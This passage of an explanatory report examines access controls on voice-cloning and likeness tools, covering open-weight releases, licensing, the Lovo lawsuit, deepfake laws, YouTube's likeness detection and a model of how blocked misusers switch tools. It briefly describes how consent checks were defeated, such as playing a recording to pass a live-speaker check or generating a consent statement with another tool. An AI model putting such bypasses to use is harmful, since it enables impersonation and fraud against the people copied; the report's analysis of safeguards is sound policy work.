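| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | By July 2025 | One year |
| Kyutai's encoder | July 2025 | Already available | None |
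| Larger VibeVoice model | September 2025 | Backup the same day | None |
| Voxtral's encoder | March 2026 | Already available in English | None in English |

The first two estimates are the least certain, because outsiders could never test Voxtral's predecessors from Meta and Microsoft directly. The table uses July 2025 because Kyutai's comparison shows several downloadable models ahead of ElevenLabs on similarity by then. A stricter approach would wait for scores on the same test, which Microsoft published in December 2025. VibeVoice Realtime scored 0.695 for similarity, against 0.662 for Voicebox and 0.643 for VALL-E 2. Using that date would lengthen the delays to about 30 and 18 months, though the public can use VibeVoice Realtime only with its fixed voices. But cruder free models may have been good enough for a scam call well before July 2025, which would shorten the useful delay.

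Either way, the time gained had shrunk to almost nothing in English by mid-2025. It may be longer in languages with fewer free models. For example, the five languages Pocket TTS added in April 2026 did not include Arabic, Hindi or Dutch, which Voxtral supports.

A delay of a year or two would matter if banks and families used it to prepare, though banks prepared unevenly during OpenAI's delay with Voice Engine.

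### The case for and against releasing everything

Privacy is a strong reason to let people run speech models themselves. A person who types everything they say into a speech device may not want a company to receive their conversations with a doctor or a partner. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer closes the service, as OpenAI did with Sora, or doesn't renew a licence.

Cost matters most to heavy users. At Mistral's price, turning a 500,000-character novel into speech costs $8, which few people would find too expensive. But someone with little sight may have a computer read to them all day. At about 54,000 characters an hour, eight hours a day would cost roughly $2,500 a year. A free model that runs on an ordinary laptop removes that charge.

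Volunteers can adapt an open-weight model to smaller languages that its developer has no commercial reason to support. One Hacker News commenter argued that a speech system with a single language is "mostly useless" to people with limited sight, because they encounter several languages across websites and apps and would rather have an old robotic voice that can read them all.

Most of the benefits of open-weight voice models don't require copying a particular person's voice. A screen reader can use a preset voice, and a Hindi speaker needs good Hindi pronunciation more than voice copying. Withholding only the encoder, the part that copies voices, therefore preserves most of the value of an open release. This is a good argument for the approach Microsoft took with its real-time model.

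The main exception is people who are losing their speech. The Bengaluru hospital could copy its patients' voices on its own computer, without sending recordings elsewhere, because its free model included the part that copies voices. A fixed-voice release would have given those patients a stranger's voice. Microsoft's offer to arrange custom voices on request could help them, but only if Microsoft responds before the operation.

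The argument against releasing the encoder is that none of the safeguards described so far would apply to people who run it themselves. A fraudster running Pocket TTS at home doesn't have to pass a speaker match or a check against a list of protected voices. There is also no account for a company to suspend or trace the recording to, as ElevenLabs did after the Biden call.

One more free model often makes little difference when several already exist, and by July 2025 this was true of Kyutai's. But every developer can make this argument, and together their releases make copying cheaper and easier. Volunteers have already made versions of Pocket TTS that run in a web browser. These remove much of the trouble that might have put off a casual user like Paul Carpenter, who made the fake Biden recording.

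A developer who is unsure how people will use voice copying has another reason to start with fixed voices: it can release copying later, but it cannot undo a release. Kyutai could still publish a copying model six months after withholding one, whereas Microsoft could not undo the ten days its model was available. Waiting has little benefit if equivalent models are already freely available, and much more if the model is clearly ahead of them.

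## Licensing performers' voices and faces, and the laws behind it

Anyone can now download a model that copies voices, so performers cannot count on developers to refuse unauthorised copies. Performers can still sell authorised copies through a likeness licence, a contract that lets a buyer use a copy of someone's voice or face. The licence sets the scope (what the buyer may do with the copy), the term (how long the permission lasts) and the price. It may also give the performer a right to approve each project.

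Suppose a narrator licenses her voice for one series of audiobooks, and the publisher then uses it in an advertisement. The publisher can't defend itself by pointing out that she agreed to be copied. She only has to show that the license didn't cover advertising. A recorded consent statement like OpenAI's wouldn't help her, because it doesn't include the scope of use.

The right to approve each project deals with the problem that caught Synthesia's actors, though it slows the buyer down.

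Since January 2025, laws in California and New York have barred enforcement of some terms in a performer's contract that let a digital copy replace work the performer would have done in person. The laws apply when the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

### The Iconic Marketplace

In November 2025, ElevenLabs opened the Iconic Marketplace, where companies can ask to license famous voices. It opened with the actor Michael Caine and more than 25 others, including Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel, Maya Angelou and Alan Turing. The company chooses whose voices are listed, so people cannot add themselves. It works with agencies such as CMG Worldwide, which manages the estates of many dead celebrities. The marketplace has since added the comic-book writer Stan Lee and characters owned by the toy company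 Hasbro.

PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices* compares ElevenLabs's licensing process to a talent agency. A company picks a voice and submits a request describing the format, audience and intended use. ElevenLabs passes the request to the rights holder, who must approve it and sign terms before anyone generates audio for commercial use. Because the request describes a project rather than a finished script, a rights holder who wants to check every line would presumably have to put that in the contract.

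Requiring the rights holder's approval is much stricter than ElevenLabs' ordinary cloning service, which checks whether the speaker is present but relies mostly on content rules to limit what the voice is used for. It is practical only for voices worth negotiating over. ElevenLabs does not appear to have published how many requests rights holders have received, approved or refused. Without those numbers, it's hard to tell whether approval is a real obstacle or most rights holders accept any respectable offer.

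When a person has died, their estate gives consent. That settles who gets paid, but an heir may have little idea whether Maya Angelou, for example, would have wanted to advertise a bank. PYMNTS describes historical voices such as Thomas Edison's and Mark Twain's as reconstructions from archival recordings, but no recording of Twain's or Alan Turing's voice is known to survive. Those two voices must be largely guesswork, so a buyer is mainly paying for the name.

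### What the actors' union negotiated

Union contracts set minimum terms so that performers with little bargaining power don't have to negotiate them alone. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract with the American film and television studios became a model for later ones. It required a studio that had scanned an actor for one film to get new consent before using the replica in another, and to give a reasonably specific description of the use.

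Pay depended on where the replica appeared. When a studio used the replica in the film it had hired the actor for, it paid for the days it estimated the actor would otherwise have worked. The actor negotiated a separate fee for any other project. Studios could also build a replica from existing footage without the actor's participation. They generally needed consent for that too, but the contract set no minimum fee.

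Consent under the 2023 contract continued after the actor's death unless the actor had limited it. An actor who signed without thinking about this could leave a studio with permission that nobody could withdraw.

SAG-AFTRA's August 2024 agreement with Narrativ, an online marketplace for audio advertising, was stricter, requiring advertisers to get the performer's consent for every advertisement. Performers set their own price, at or above the union minimum for an audio commercial. The union's 2025 video game contract let performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Without that right, a games company could have kept using a replica to produce a striking actor's lines.

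These terms give performers more control than most of the consent checks described so far, but they bind only companies that have signed them. They don't help an actor who takes a small job online from an anonymous buyer.

### What Lehrman and Sage agreed to

Two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, took jobs of that kind. The buyer was Lovo, one of the cloning companies that did badly in the Consumer Reports test. *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), the federal judge's ruling on whether their lawsuit could go ahead, sets out the actors' account.

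In October 2019, a user of the freelance website Fiverr asked Sage to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. He told her that the recordings would stay inside the company and so would "not require rights of any sort". She received $400. The following May, another anonymous user hired Lehrman for $1,200, saying the recordings were for internal, academic research. At Lehrman's request, the user guaranteed that they would serve no other purpose. The actors allege that the first user was a Lovo co-founder, and Lovo's lawyers later identified the second as an employee.

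The actors discovered the clones when they heard a podcast partly narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. Its producers had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which confirmed that the voice came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman", and promised paying subscribers full commercial rights. According to the actors, Kyle Snow was the software's default voice. Lovo had also played Sage's real recording beside her clone in a pitch to investors.

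Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned", that the two voices sold very little and that it had removed them. The actors dispute the last claim.

Lovo's best argument about scope came from Fiverr's standard terms, which let a buyer use a voice recording for any purpose except commercials. Those terms alone might well have allowed an AI voice. But Oetken found it plausible that the chat messages had replaced the standard licence with a narrower one. He was also willing to treat messages sent under usernames as written contracts. If a performer asks how a buyer will use a recording, the buyer's written answer may therefore limit what the licence allows.

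### What the court decided

Lovo had asked the court to dismiss every claim. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would give them a remedy, so the July 2025 ruling did not establish that Lovo had done what the actors alleged.

| Claim | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead |
| Commercial use of a voice without written consent, under New York civil rights law | Goes ahead |
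| Misleading subscribers about their commercial rights, under New York consumer law | Goes ahead |
| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Goes ahead |
| Copyright, for training Lovo's model on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to try again |
| Copyright, for the clones' new speech | Dismissed |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed |
| Fraud | Dismissed |

Copyright protects a particular recording, but US law allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates it, however closely. A clone saying new words therefore doesn't infringe copyright in the recordings used to make it, so the actors needed a law that protects the voice itself.

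New York law forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and Judge Oetken held that this covers digital clones, even those given invented names. He also rejected Lovo's argument that the actors had sued too late. The time limit is one year from first publication, but republishing the material can restart it, and a clone keeps producing new speech for as long as customers use it.

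Oetken noted that Lovo's subscribers could be liable under the same law, even though they had paid for the right to use the voices. That risk gives customers a reason to ask a cloning company where its voices come from, which few would have done in 2020.

The actors revised their complaint at the end of July 2025, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *lerhman v lovo*. On 27 May 2026, less than three weeks before the hearing on that request, Lovo filed for liquidation, as recorded in its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Judge Oetken put the case on hold the next day, and the court never heard the argument for dismissal.

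Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. A company with nearly 14 times as many assets as debts would not normally need to liquidate, so the liabilities figure presumably leaves out anything the actors might win. The Miami Herald reports that the court lists the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, meaning that creditors can expect little or nothing. That label can change if the official handling the bankruptcy finds money to distribute.

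Lehrman and Sage have established a useful reading of New York law, but so far they have had no trial and received no damages. Other performers may benefit from it more than they do, particularly against companies that can afford to pay.

### Which laws reach the tool maker

Most laws on impersonation punish the person who misuses a copy, so the company that made copying easy faces little legal risk. In the fake Biden case, for example, none of the penalties fell on ElevenLabs. A few laws and proposals extend liability to such companies.

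| Law or proposal | What it asks of the tool maker | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's deep-synthesis rules | Check users' identities and prompt them to get separate consent | In force since January 2023 |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Don't supply tools made mainly for unauthorised copying | In force since July 2024 |
| US NO FAKES Act | Similar liability in the 2025 version, plus removal duties for platforms | Through committee, blocked on the Senate floor |
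| Denmark's likeness bill | Little directly, as it mainly targets sharing | Introduced in October 2026 |
| Save Our Voices Now (UK) | Prove that the person consented | Campaign and petition |

China's rules cover AI systems that generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity-card number, before letting them publish. When a tool can edit a face or voice, the provider must also prompt the user to notify the person concerned and obtain their separate consent, meaning consent to this specific use. This second duty requires only a prompt, not a check that the person consented. A company could arguably comply by showing a notice on the screen, which would stop a fraudster no better than a tick box does. The identity rule is probably more effective because it makes users easier to trace.

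In June 2025 China's internet regulator announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse. The campaign's targets included tools that cloned voices or altered faces without permission, but the total also covers many other violations, so it doesn't show how often the regulator acted over consent.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects everyone's voice, not just singers'. It covers people who publish unauthorised copies and anyone who supplies a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. An app sold for undressing people in photographs would fit that description. A general voice-cloning service could argue that most of its customers make ordinary narration, which is probably true. No court appears to have held a cloning company liable under this part of the law.

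The NO FAKES Act is a bill that would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove AI deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The version introduced in 2025 would also have made companies liable for products designed primarily to produce unauthorised replicas, much as Tennessee law does. It would have limited licences granted by living adults to ten years and required a reasonably specific description of the uses, which would have ruled out the perpetual, unlimited contracts that some actors have signed.

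Despite the unanimous vote, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked the bill on 30 September when Marsha Blackburn, one of its cosponsors, brought it to the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

On 8 October 2026, the Danish government introduced a bill that would stop people from sharing lifelike imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The bill still needed parliament's approval, although The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026) had reported in August that Denmark had already passed the law. A right of this kind would help the person shown to get a video taken down, but a company could still sell the software that made it.

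Save Our Voices Now (2026) calls for British law to give everyone ownership of their voice and to place "the legal burden of proving consent" on the AI developer. British courts could then enforce the right against any platform with users in Britain, wherever it is based. More than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan and Hugh Bonneville, have backed the campaign, which has sent an open letter to the prime minister.

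In New York, the burden of proof is on the person suing, who has to show that there was no written consent. Lehrman and Sage could manage this because they had kept their messages, but a stranger whose voice turns up in an app may not know how the company got it. Under the British proposal, a company that relied on a tick box would have nothing to show the court, while one that had kept a consent recording and a successful speaker match would be in a much better position.

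Courts are also starting to allow claims against tool makers under older laws. In October 2026, a California judge rejected Google's attempt to end a lawsuit by the radio presenter David Greene over an AI voice in its NotebookLM product, according to *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026). *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) describes a similar decision about Suno, a music generator. Musicians object that Suno's users can type an artist's name and get songs that evoke that artist, and they are relying on publicity rights in more than a dozen states. Neither case has produced a final judgment. In August, Google and Meta were also seeking dismissal of separate claims from audiobook narrators, according to *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (MediaPost, 2026).

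### Finding copies after they are made

YouTube controls the distribution of AI copies rather than their creation. Its likeness detection software scans new uploads for AI-altered videos of people who have enrolled their faces. The enrolled person reviews the matches and can ask for removal, and YouTube can now block matching videos (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). When YouTube opened the system to creators in October 2025, it required them to supply a photo ID and a short video of themselves. YouTube therefore checked the identity of the person seeking protection, whereas a cloning service would normally check the person making the copy.

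This approach has the advantage of working regardless of which tool made the video. A fake made with a downloaded model can still match an enrolled face, even though it has no account or watermark behind it and never went through a cloning company's consent check.

In September 2026, YouTube announced that it was adding voice to its likeness detection. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes voice as an extra layer to make matches more accurate, and *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) indicates that it would arrive later. *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) reports that on 4 December YouTube began introducing a separate tool that looks for AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices. Artists can ask for a matching track to be removed or leave it up. If likeness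 detection uses ordinary speech only to support a face match, however, it could miss a cloned speaking voice in a video that doesn't show the person's face.

Likeness detection resembles Content ID, YouTube's older system for finding copyrighted music and video. Content ID lets a copyright owner leave a matching video online and collect the advertising money, but Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that likeness claims offer no share of the revenue. A performer can therefore use likeness detection to block a copy but not to license it for payment. Uploaders can dispute a claim on four grounds, and a blocked video does not count as a strike against their account. This seems fair, because some blocked videos will be legitimate parody or real footage that the software has misjudged.

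Until recently, the scheme was most useful to people with a public career. On 8 December 2026, Bell (2026) reported in *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection* that all account holders could now join through the mobile app. The father in the earlier example and his daughter could both enrol, but the scheme would not warn them about a cloned voice on the telephone or a video passed around on WhatsApp.

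### Does licensing protect only the famous?

PYMNTS objects that the Iconic Marketplace protects only the voices it licenses. A licence can guarantee that Michael Caine gets paid and keeps a veto, but it cannot stop someone from cloning an executive's voice to authorise a bank transfer.

This is right about fraud. Someone planning to steal money will not apply for a licence, and the threat of a lawsuit over voice rights adds little to the threat of prison.

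But a lot of unauthorised copying isn't fraud. The producers of the podcast that used Lehrman's voice had paid for a subscription that supposedly included commercial rights, and they would presumably have been happy with a properly licensed voice. Businesses like this publish under their own names and can be sued, so a reliable source of licensed voices helps them avoid legal trouble. Licensing probably does the most good among buyers like these, who want to obey the law.

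The law behind licensing also protects people who are not celebrities. Lehrman and Sage were working actors whose names few listeners would know. Their trademark claim failed partly because they had not shown that the public associated their voices with a particular source, which a star could do more easily. Their claim under New York's civil rights law, which covers any living person, survived. Blackburn says the NO FAKES Act would also protect "students and everyday Americans" as well as artists, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). Cost is the harder problem for ordinary people. Few of them could pay for a long case against a technology company, and the company may have gone bankrupt by the time they win.

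A busy licensing market could also make such cases easier to win. The fraud claim against Lovo failed partly because the actors had not put a figure on what their recordings were worth, as opposed to what Lovo had paid. In 2019 and 2020, the right to clone a voice hardly had a going rate. If thousands of performers sell licences, courts will have prices to compare.

Working actors complain that licensing may hurt them even when everyone follows the rules. A documentary maker who can license a dead star's voice has less reason to hire a living narrator. Requiring consent doesn't prevent this, because the star's estate is entitled to agree. Union minimums help a little by keeping replicas from being much cheaper than people, but they apply only to productions the union covers.

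Requiring developers to prove consent would do more to curb unlicensed tools than any licence could. Commercial services could adapt, because several already collect the necessary recordings, but a developer that publishes a complete copying model could not comply, because it never learns whose voices people copy with it. A strict version of the British proposal might therefore effectively ban the release of such models in the country, even to hospitals and patients who need to run them privately.

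## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the main schemes. The last column shows whether people could get roughly the same ability elsewhere without meeting a comparable condition.

| Scheme | Condition for use | Evidence required | Known failures | Known exclusions | Ungated equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft custom voices | Approved customer and use, speaker's consent | Application, recorded statement, speaker match | None known | Anyone without a Microsoft account team | Yes, by January 2023 |
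| OpenAI Custom Voices | Eligible customer, speaker's consent | Sales approval, recorded statement, speaker match | None known | Private individuals, speakers of unlisted languages | Yes |
| ElevenLabs instant clones and Speechify, before 2026 changes | Right to use the voice | User's word (ElevenLabs also screened famous voices) | Fake Biden call, two outside tests | Few | Yes |
| The same services, late 2026 | Speaker takes part | Live reading, speaker match | None known, but no outside test yet | Absent speakers, people who cannot read aloud | Yes |
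| Apple Personal Voice | User supplies own voice | Live reading of prompted phrases | None known | People whose speech has gone | Yes |
| ElevenLabs Impact Program | Speech loss | Confirmation by a charity | None known | Patients no charity covers | Yes |
| Synthesia | Consent, permitted content | Recorded consent, moderation | Three propaganda campaigns | Small groups with political messages | Yes, by 2026 |
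| Sora characters | Consent of the person shown | Live recording of face and voice | Cranston videos, bypass by a detection company | Users with only a photograph, until March 2026 | Yes, by 2026 |
| Grok's account on X | Paid subscription | Successful payment | Free access by other routes, continued abuse | Non-subscribers with harmless requests | Yes |
| Kyutai and Mistral downloads without an encoder | Copying unavailable | None | Skilled users can reportedly rebuild missing parts | Everyone, including people copying themselves | Yes, in English |
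| Iconic Marketplace | Rights holder's approval | Project request, signed terms | None known | Performers ElevenLabs did not choose | Yes |

Because the last column hardly varies, these cases provide little evidence of how well strict access controls work when people have no alternative tool. Meta's Voicebox and Microsoft's VALL-E 2 had no free equivalent for a year or two, but their developers withheld them from everyone.

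### How the gates failed

Most of the failures are of five kinds, and some cases belong to more than one.

Companies often made no real check for consent. Four of the six in the Consumer Reports test accepted the user's word, as Sora later did for photographs of friends and family. This is fairly easy to fix, and ElevenLabs and Speechify have since added live readings.

Other companies checked the wrong thing. X checked whether a user could pay, not whether the woman in the photograph had agreed. Resemble AI meant to check for a live speaker but in practice checked only for live sound. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), the Consumer Reports investigators got past this check by playing a recording of their colleague, although the resulting clone wasn't "compelling". They also noted that a user could get past Descript's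 consent statement by generating it with another company's tool. Synthesia's moderators looked for falsehoods, but the rule they had to enforce was about political topics.

In a third group of cases, people gave real consent and someone went beyond what they had agreed to. Synthesia's actors agreed to be copied, but not to have their copies praise a military ruler. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiences among voice actors. One said that a game company had cloned her voice to produce replacement lines instead of hiring her to record them. Another said that people who modify games had used an AI voice generator to make characters perform pornography in the actor's voice. Actors have started to protect themselves by refusing vague requests for long auditions, which they suspect are used to collect training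 material. A speaker match can't prevent any of this, because the voice does belong to the person who gave consent.

Some rules left people out, which can mean refusing legitimate users, such as a patient who can no longer read a sentence aloud, or failing to protect potential victims. ElevenLabs' list of protected voices did not include the French president in 2024. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, reported that scammers had impersonated a sheriff. A sheriff may well have hours of speech online but not be famous enough for anyone to add him to such a list.

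Finally, some companies loosened a safeguard, apparently under commercial pressure. Synthesia relaxed filters that had blocked paying customers' legitimate work, and Kyutai released voice copying after free competitors had left little reason to withhold it. The image generator Stable Diffusion may be a clearer example. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stability AI, the developer, removed adult material from the training data for version 2.0. Users complained, and the company appears to have included such material again in a later version. The motive in each case is partly a guess, because companies rarely admit to weakening a safeguard for money, and a filter that blocks too much legitimate work should be loosened anyway.

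Commercial pressure can also lead to stricter controls. Civitai, a site where people share AI models, banned models of real people in May 2025 after new regulations and pressure from payment processors.

A few cases don't fit any of these kinds. The two actors suing Lovo allege that the company itself copied their voices without permission, and no check on customers can stop a company from doing that. Paul Carpenter may have believed that Biden's campaign had authorised the fake call. Microsoft added its restrictions to VibeVoice after other people already had the model.

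### A simple model of substitution

A gate reduces misuse overall only if some of the people it blocks fail to find another tool. A simple formula gives the size of the reduction:

fall in successful misuse = g × b × (1 − s)

Here g is the share of misuse that would have involved the gated tools, b is the share of that misuse the gate blocks, and s is the share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere.

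Suppose there would be 1,000 successful misuses without the gate, and half would involve gated tools (g = 0.5). If the gate blocks 90% of those 500 (b = 0.9), it blocks 450. If 80% of the blocked users succeed with another tool (s = 0.8), 360 of those misuses still happen, so the gate prevents 90 and total misuse falls by 9%. If 10% of blocked users succeed elsewhere (s = 0.1), the same gate prevents 405 and total misuse falls by 40.5%.

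All the inputs in this table are illustrative:

| Situation | g | b | s | Fall in misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good gate, easy substitutes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9% |
| Perfect gate, easy substitutes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Good gate, poor substitutes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 40.5% |
| Most companies adopt the gate | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 28.8% |

In this example, making a good gate perfect gains one percentage point when substitutes are easy to find. Getting more companies to adopt the same gate gains much more, because more attempts at misuse face a gate and blocked users have fewer alternatives. This supports the Center for Countering Digital Hate's argument for industry-wide standards.

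The gate turns away just as many legitimate users when substitutes are easy to find. If it also turned away 200 honest customers, it would shut out about two of them for each misuse prevented when s is 0.8, but about one for every two misuses prevented when s is 0.1. Some of those customers would find another tool too, but an honest business is more likely than a fraudster to care about the licence.

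The model counts every misuse equally, although a criminal group can do far more damage than a teenager playing a joke. It also leaves out defences that work regardless of which tool someone used. For example, Arshad reports a voice expert's advice that every family should have a safe word. Safe words wouldn't help against fake pictures, but if they stopped a fifth of fake emergency calls, they would stop that share whether the voice came from a company's tool or a downloaded one.

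### How much gates block, and how many people switch

Outside tests give rough values for b, which depends heavily on whose voice the user wants to copy. In the 2024 test with politicians' voices, b was about 63% for ElevenLabs and zero for the other five tools. For a private person, whose voice would not be on ElevenLabs' list, b would have been close to zero for ElevenLabs as well.

There seems to be no direct measurement of s for voice cloning. The best evidence concerns sexual deepfakes, and it points in different directions.

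OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with controlled access and several content filters. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it successfully on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, and within months communities had formed to make such images with it. OpenAI's restrictions may therefore have blocked nearly all of this misuse on DALL-E 2 without preventing much of it elsewhere for long.

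Version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion had a similar effect. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images and found 128 results for version 2 and more than 179,000 for the first generation. Differences in design or popularity may explain part of the gap. But people could keep using the older model, and one user wrote that the community had "abandoned" the new one because it couldn't make sexual content.

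The evidence on Civitai's ban on models of real people is more mixed. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, a 2025 survey of Civitai, had counted 33,804 add-ons designed to reproduce real people. After the ban, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, equal to about 15% of that earlier count. The ban may have removed most of the supply, but the share of users who found a substitute could be much higher than 15%, because people probably re-uploaded the most popular add-ons first and anyone who had already downloaded one could keep using it.

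Kamachee and colleagues reject the argument that safeguards are pointless once an unsafe model is available. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and even a small obstacle may stop them. The researchers compare this to online piracy, citing a finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it instead, while a fake nude of a classmate has no legal version. The surge in Grok images is more relevant evidence that convenience matters.

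A new tool can also increase misuse when others already exist. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found a drastic increase in downloadable deepfake models in August 2024, the month the new image model Flux came out. The timing suggests that a better or more convenient tool attracts additional misuse, though it doesn't prove that Flux caused the whole increase.

The share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere, s, probably varies a lot between users. If half of blocked users are casual and only 10% of them succeed elsewhere, while the other half are determined and 90% succeed, the average s is 0.5. With the same g and b as before, misuse would fall by 22.5%. Casual users would account for nine-tenths of the prevented cases, so losses from organised fraud would fall by much less.

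Determined users can also pay for help. Sharma and colleagues cite a report by the security company Kaspersky that underground sellers charge from $300 to $20,000 a minute for high-quality fake video and audio. These prices suggest that convincing fakes still take some skill to make, but also that criminals without that skill can buy them.

### What fraud and incident data show

To estimate g, investigators would need to know which tools people used, and the main fraud statistics do not record this.

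The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers just over a million complaints made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, of which 22,364 (2.2%) had a connection to AI. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses (about 71%). These scams use chat programs to write to thousands of people, as well as fake videos and voices of celebrities and executives, so most of the losses may not involve the cloned voice of a private person.

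Businesses lost more than $30 million in AI-related cases of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or other official to get a payment. That is about 1% of all reported losses to this kind of fraud. The FBI mentions both AI-written emails and cloned voices but gives no separate figure for voices.

The FBI groups these cases by type of crime. "AI related" is an extra tracking label that can be added only after a crime type is chosen, and it doesn't identify the company or model involved.

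The FBI cites the gap between AI-related investment losses and total investment losses, which exceeded $8 billion, as evidence that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. But the gap alone doesn't show how much AI use victims missed, since some of those scams presumably involved no AI.

A survey gives a very different impression, but it makes a rare event look common by including scams against people the respondents knew. According to IT Brew, 25% of the 7,000 people the security company McAfee surveyed in 2023 had experienced an AI voice-cloning scam or knew someone who had. If each respondent would hear about scams against 100 acquaintances, and victims were spread evenly, one victim in every 350 people would be enough to produce that 25%. Respondents may also have been wrong about whether a voice was cloned.

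The FBI figures cannot show whether stricter access controls have helped. The bureau did not use an AI label in its 2023 or 2024 figures, and ElevenLabs and Speechify tightened their checks during 2026. Full-year figures for 2026 will allow a first comparison, but a rise could mean more fraud or more victims who recognise AI.

Collections of individual incidents contain more detail. Sharma and colleagues searched four sources, including the FBI's complaint centre and a public database of AI incidents, and found 734 possible cases of harm from synthetic voices. They reviewed each one and kept 569. They also analysed 2,221 Reddit posts and comments and 1,067 reports from 187 people in the United States, about half of them voice actors.

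V.O.I.C.E. is a classification of 82 specific risks in six groups: privacy and safety, security and espionage, false information, individual and labour rights, failures by platforms, and psychological harm. Many of these risks do not involve a caller asking for money, so fraud losses are a poor measure of the total harm.

Most of the incidents involved "unknown deepfake technology", which is probably the most important finding for estimating g. The cases with a known tool aren't a fair sample. Investigators could connect the Wolf News videos to Synthesia because they found the same faces in its catalogue, whereas a voice made with a downloaded model may leave no such clue. An estimate based only on identified cases would therefore probably exaggerate the share of misuse that depends on companies' services.

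The incident counts also don't measure how common each harm is, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim that they do. The databases list 262 victims who were celebrities or other high-profile people and 235 from the general public. Famous people surely make up a smaller share of actual victims, but their cases are more likely to get into the news. The direct reports include both harms people had experienced and harms they only feared.

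### Why strict gates have few reported abuses

The strictest schemes in the comparison table have no known cases of fraud, but this does not show that their checks work, because there are other possible explanations.

The simplest explanation for why approved-customer schemes have fewer known cases of misuse is that they have fewer users. Suppose one customer in 10,000 misuses a voice-cloning service, whatever checks it has. A service with a million users would have about 100 misusers, while an approved-customer scheme with 500 users would have a 95% chance of having none. If the public learns which tool was used in only one of every 50 cases, it would hear of about two cases at the open service and almost certainly none at the approved-customer scheme. Their records would look very different even though the approval requirement had no effect on how customers behaved.

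These numbers are invented, and Microsoft and OpenAI do not publish the customer counts needed to replace them. An access control can also work partly by keeping the number of users small, if the people it keeps out include many fraudsters.

The gate may also deter some people from applying. In the model, b should include them, but their number is hard to measure.

The lack of reports may also mean that people have stayed silent. A company that discovers misuse by an approved customer can close the account without telling anyone, and a business that loses money may prefer to avoid publicity. Outsiders have also tested open services far more thoroughly, because a campaign group or law student can sign up for one in minutes. ElevenLabs' failures before 2026 became known partly through such testing.

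Companies could settle some of this by publishing how many customers they have, how many they refuse and how many accounts they close for misuse. They could also let independent testers through the customer approval stage to see how well the later checks work.

### What gates did besides blocking

An access control that fails to stop misuse can still help someone respond to it. ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the fake Biden call within a week, and Synthesia banned the customer who made the Burkina Faso videos. But in most incidents the technology used is unknown, so victims often don't know which company to contact.

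Gates can also help establish who is legally responsible. A customer who ticks a box to confirm that a speaker agreed has made a specific statement that a court can test. A consent recording protects an honest customer if the speaker later denies agreeing.

The company can also be legally responsible. Consumer Reports argued that voice-cloning products with minimal safeguards may break existing consumer protection laws, and called for a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent. Now that several companies use such checks, a competitor will find it harder to argue that the checks are impractical.

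The spread of these checks may also have encouraged a norm of asking for consent first. Microsoft required a recorded consent statement in 2021, and by late 2026 OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Speechify also required the speaker to make a recording. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites hosting downloadable models also require evidence of consent before anyone can upload a model of a real person. A site could enforce this rule even though it can't control what people do with a model after downloading it.

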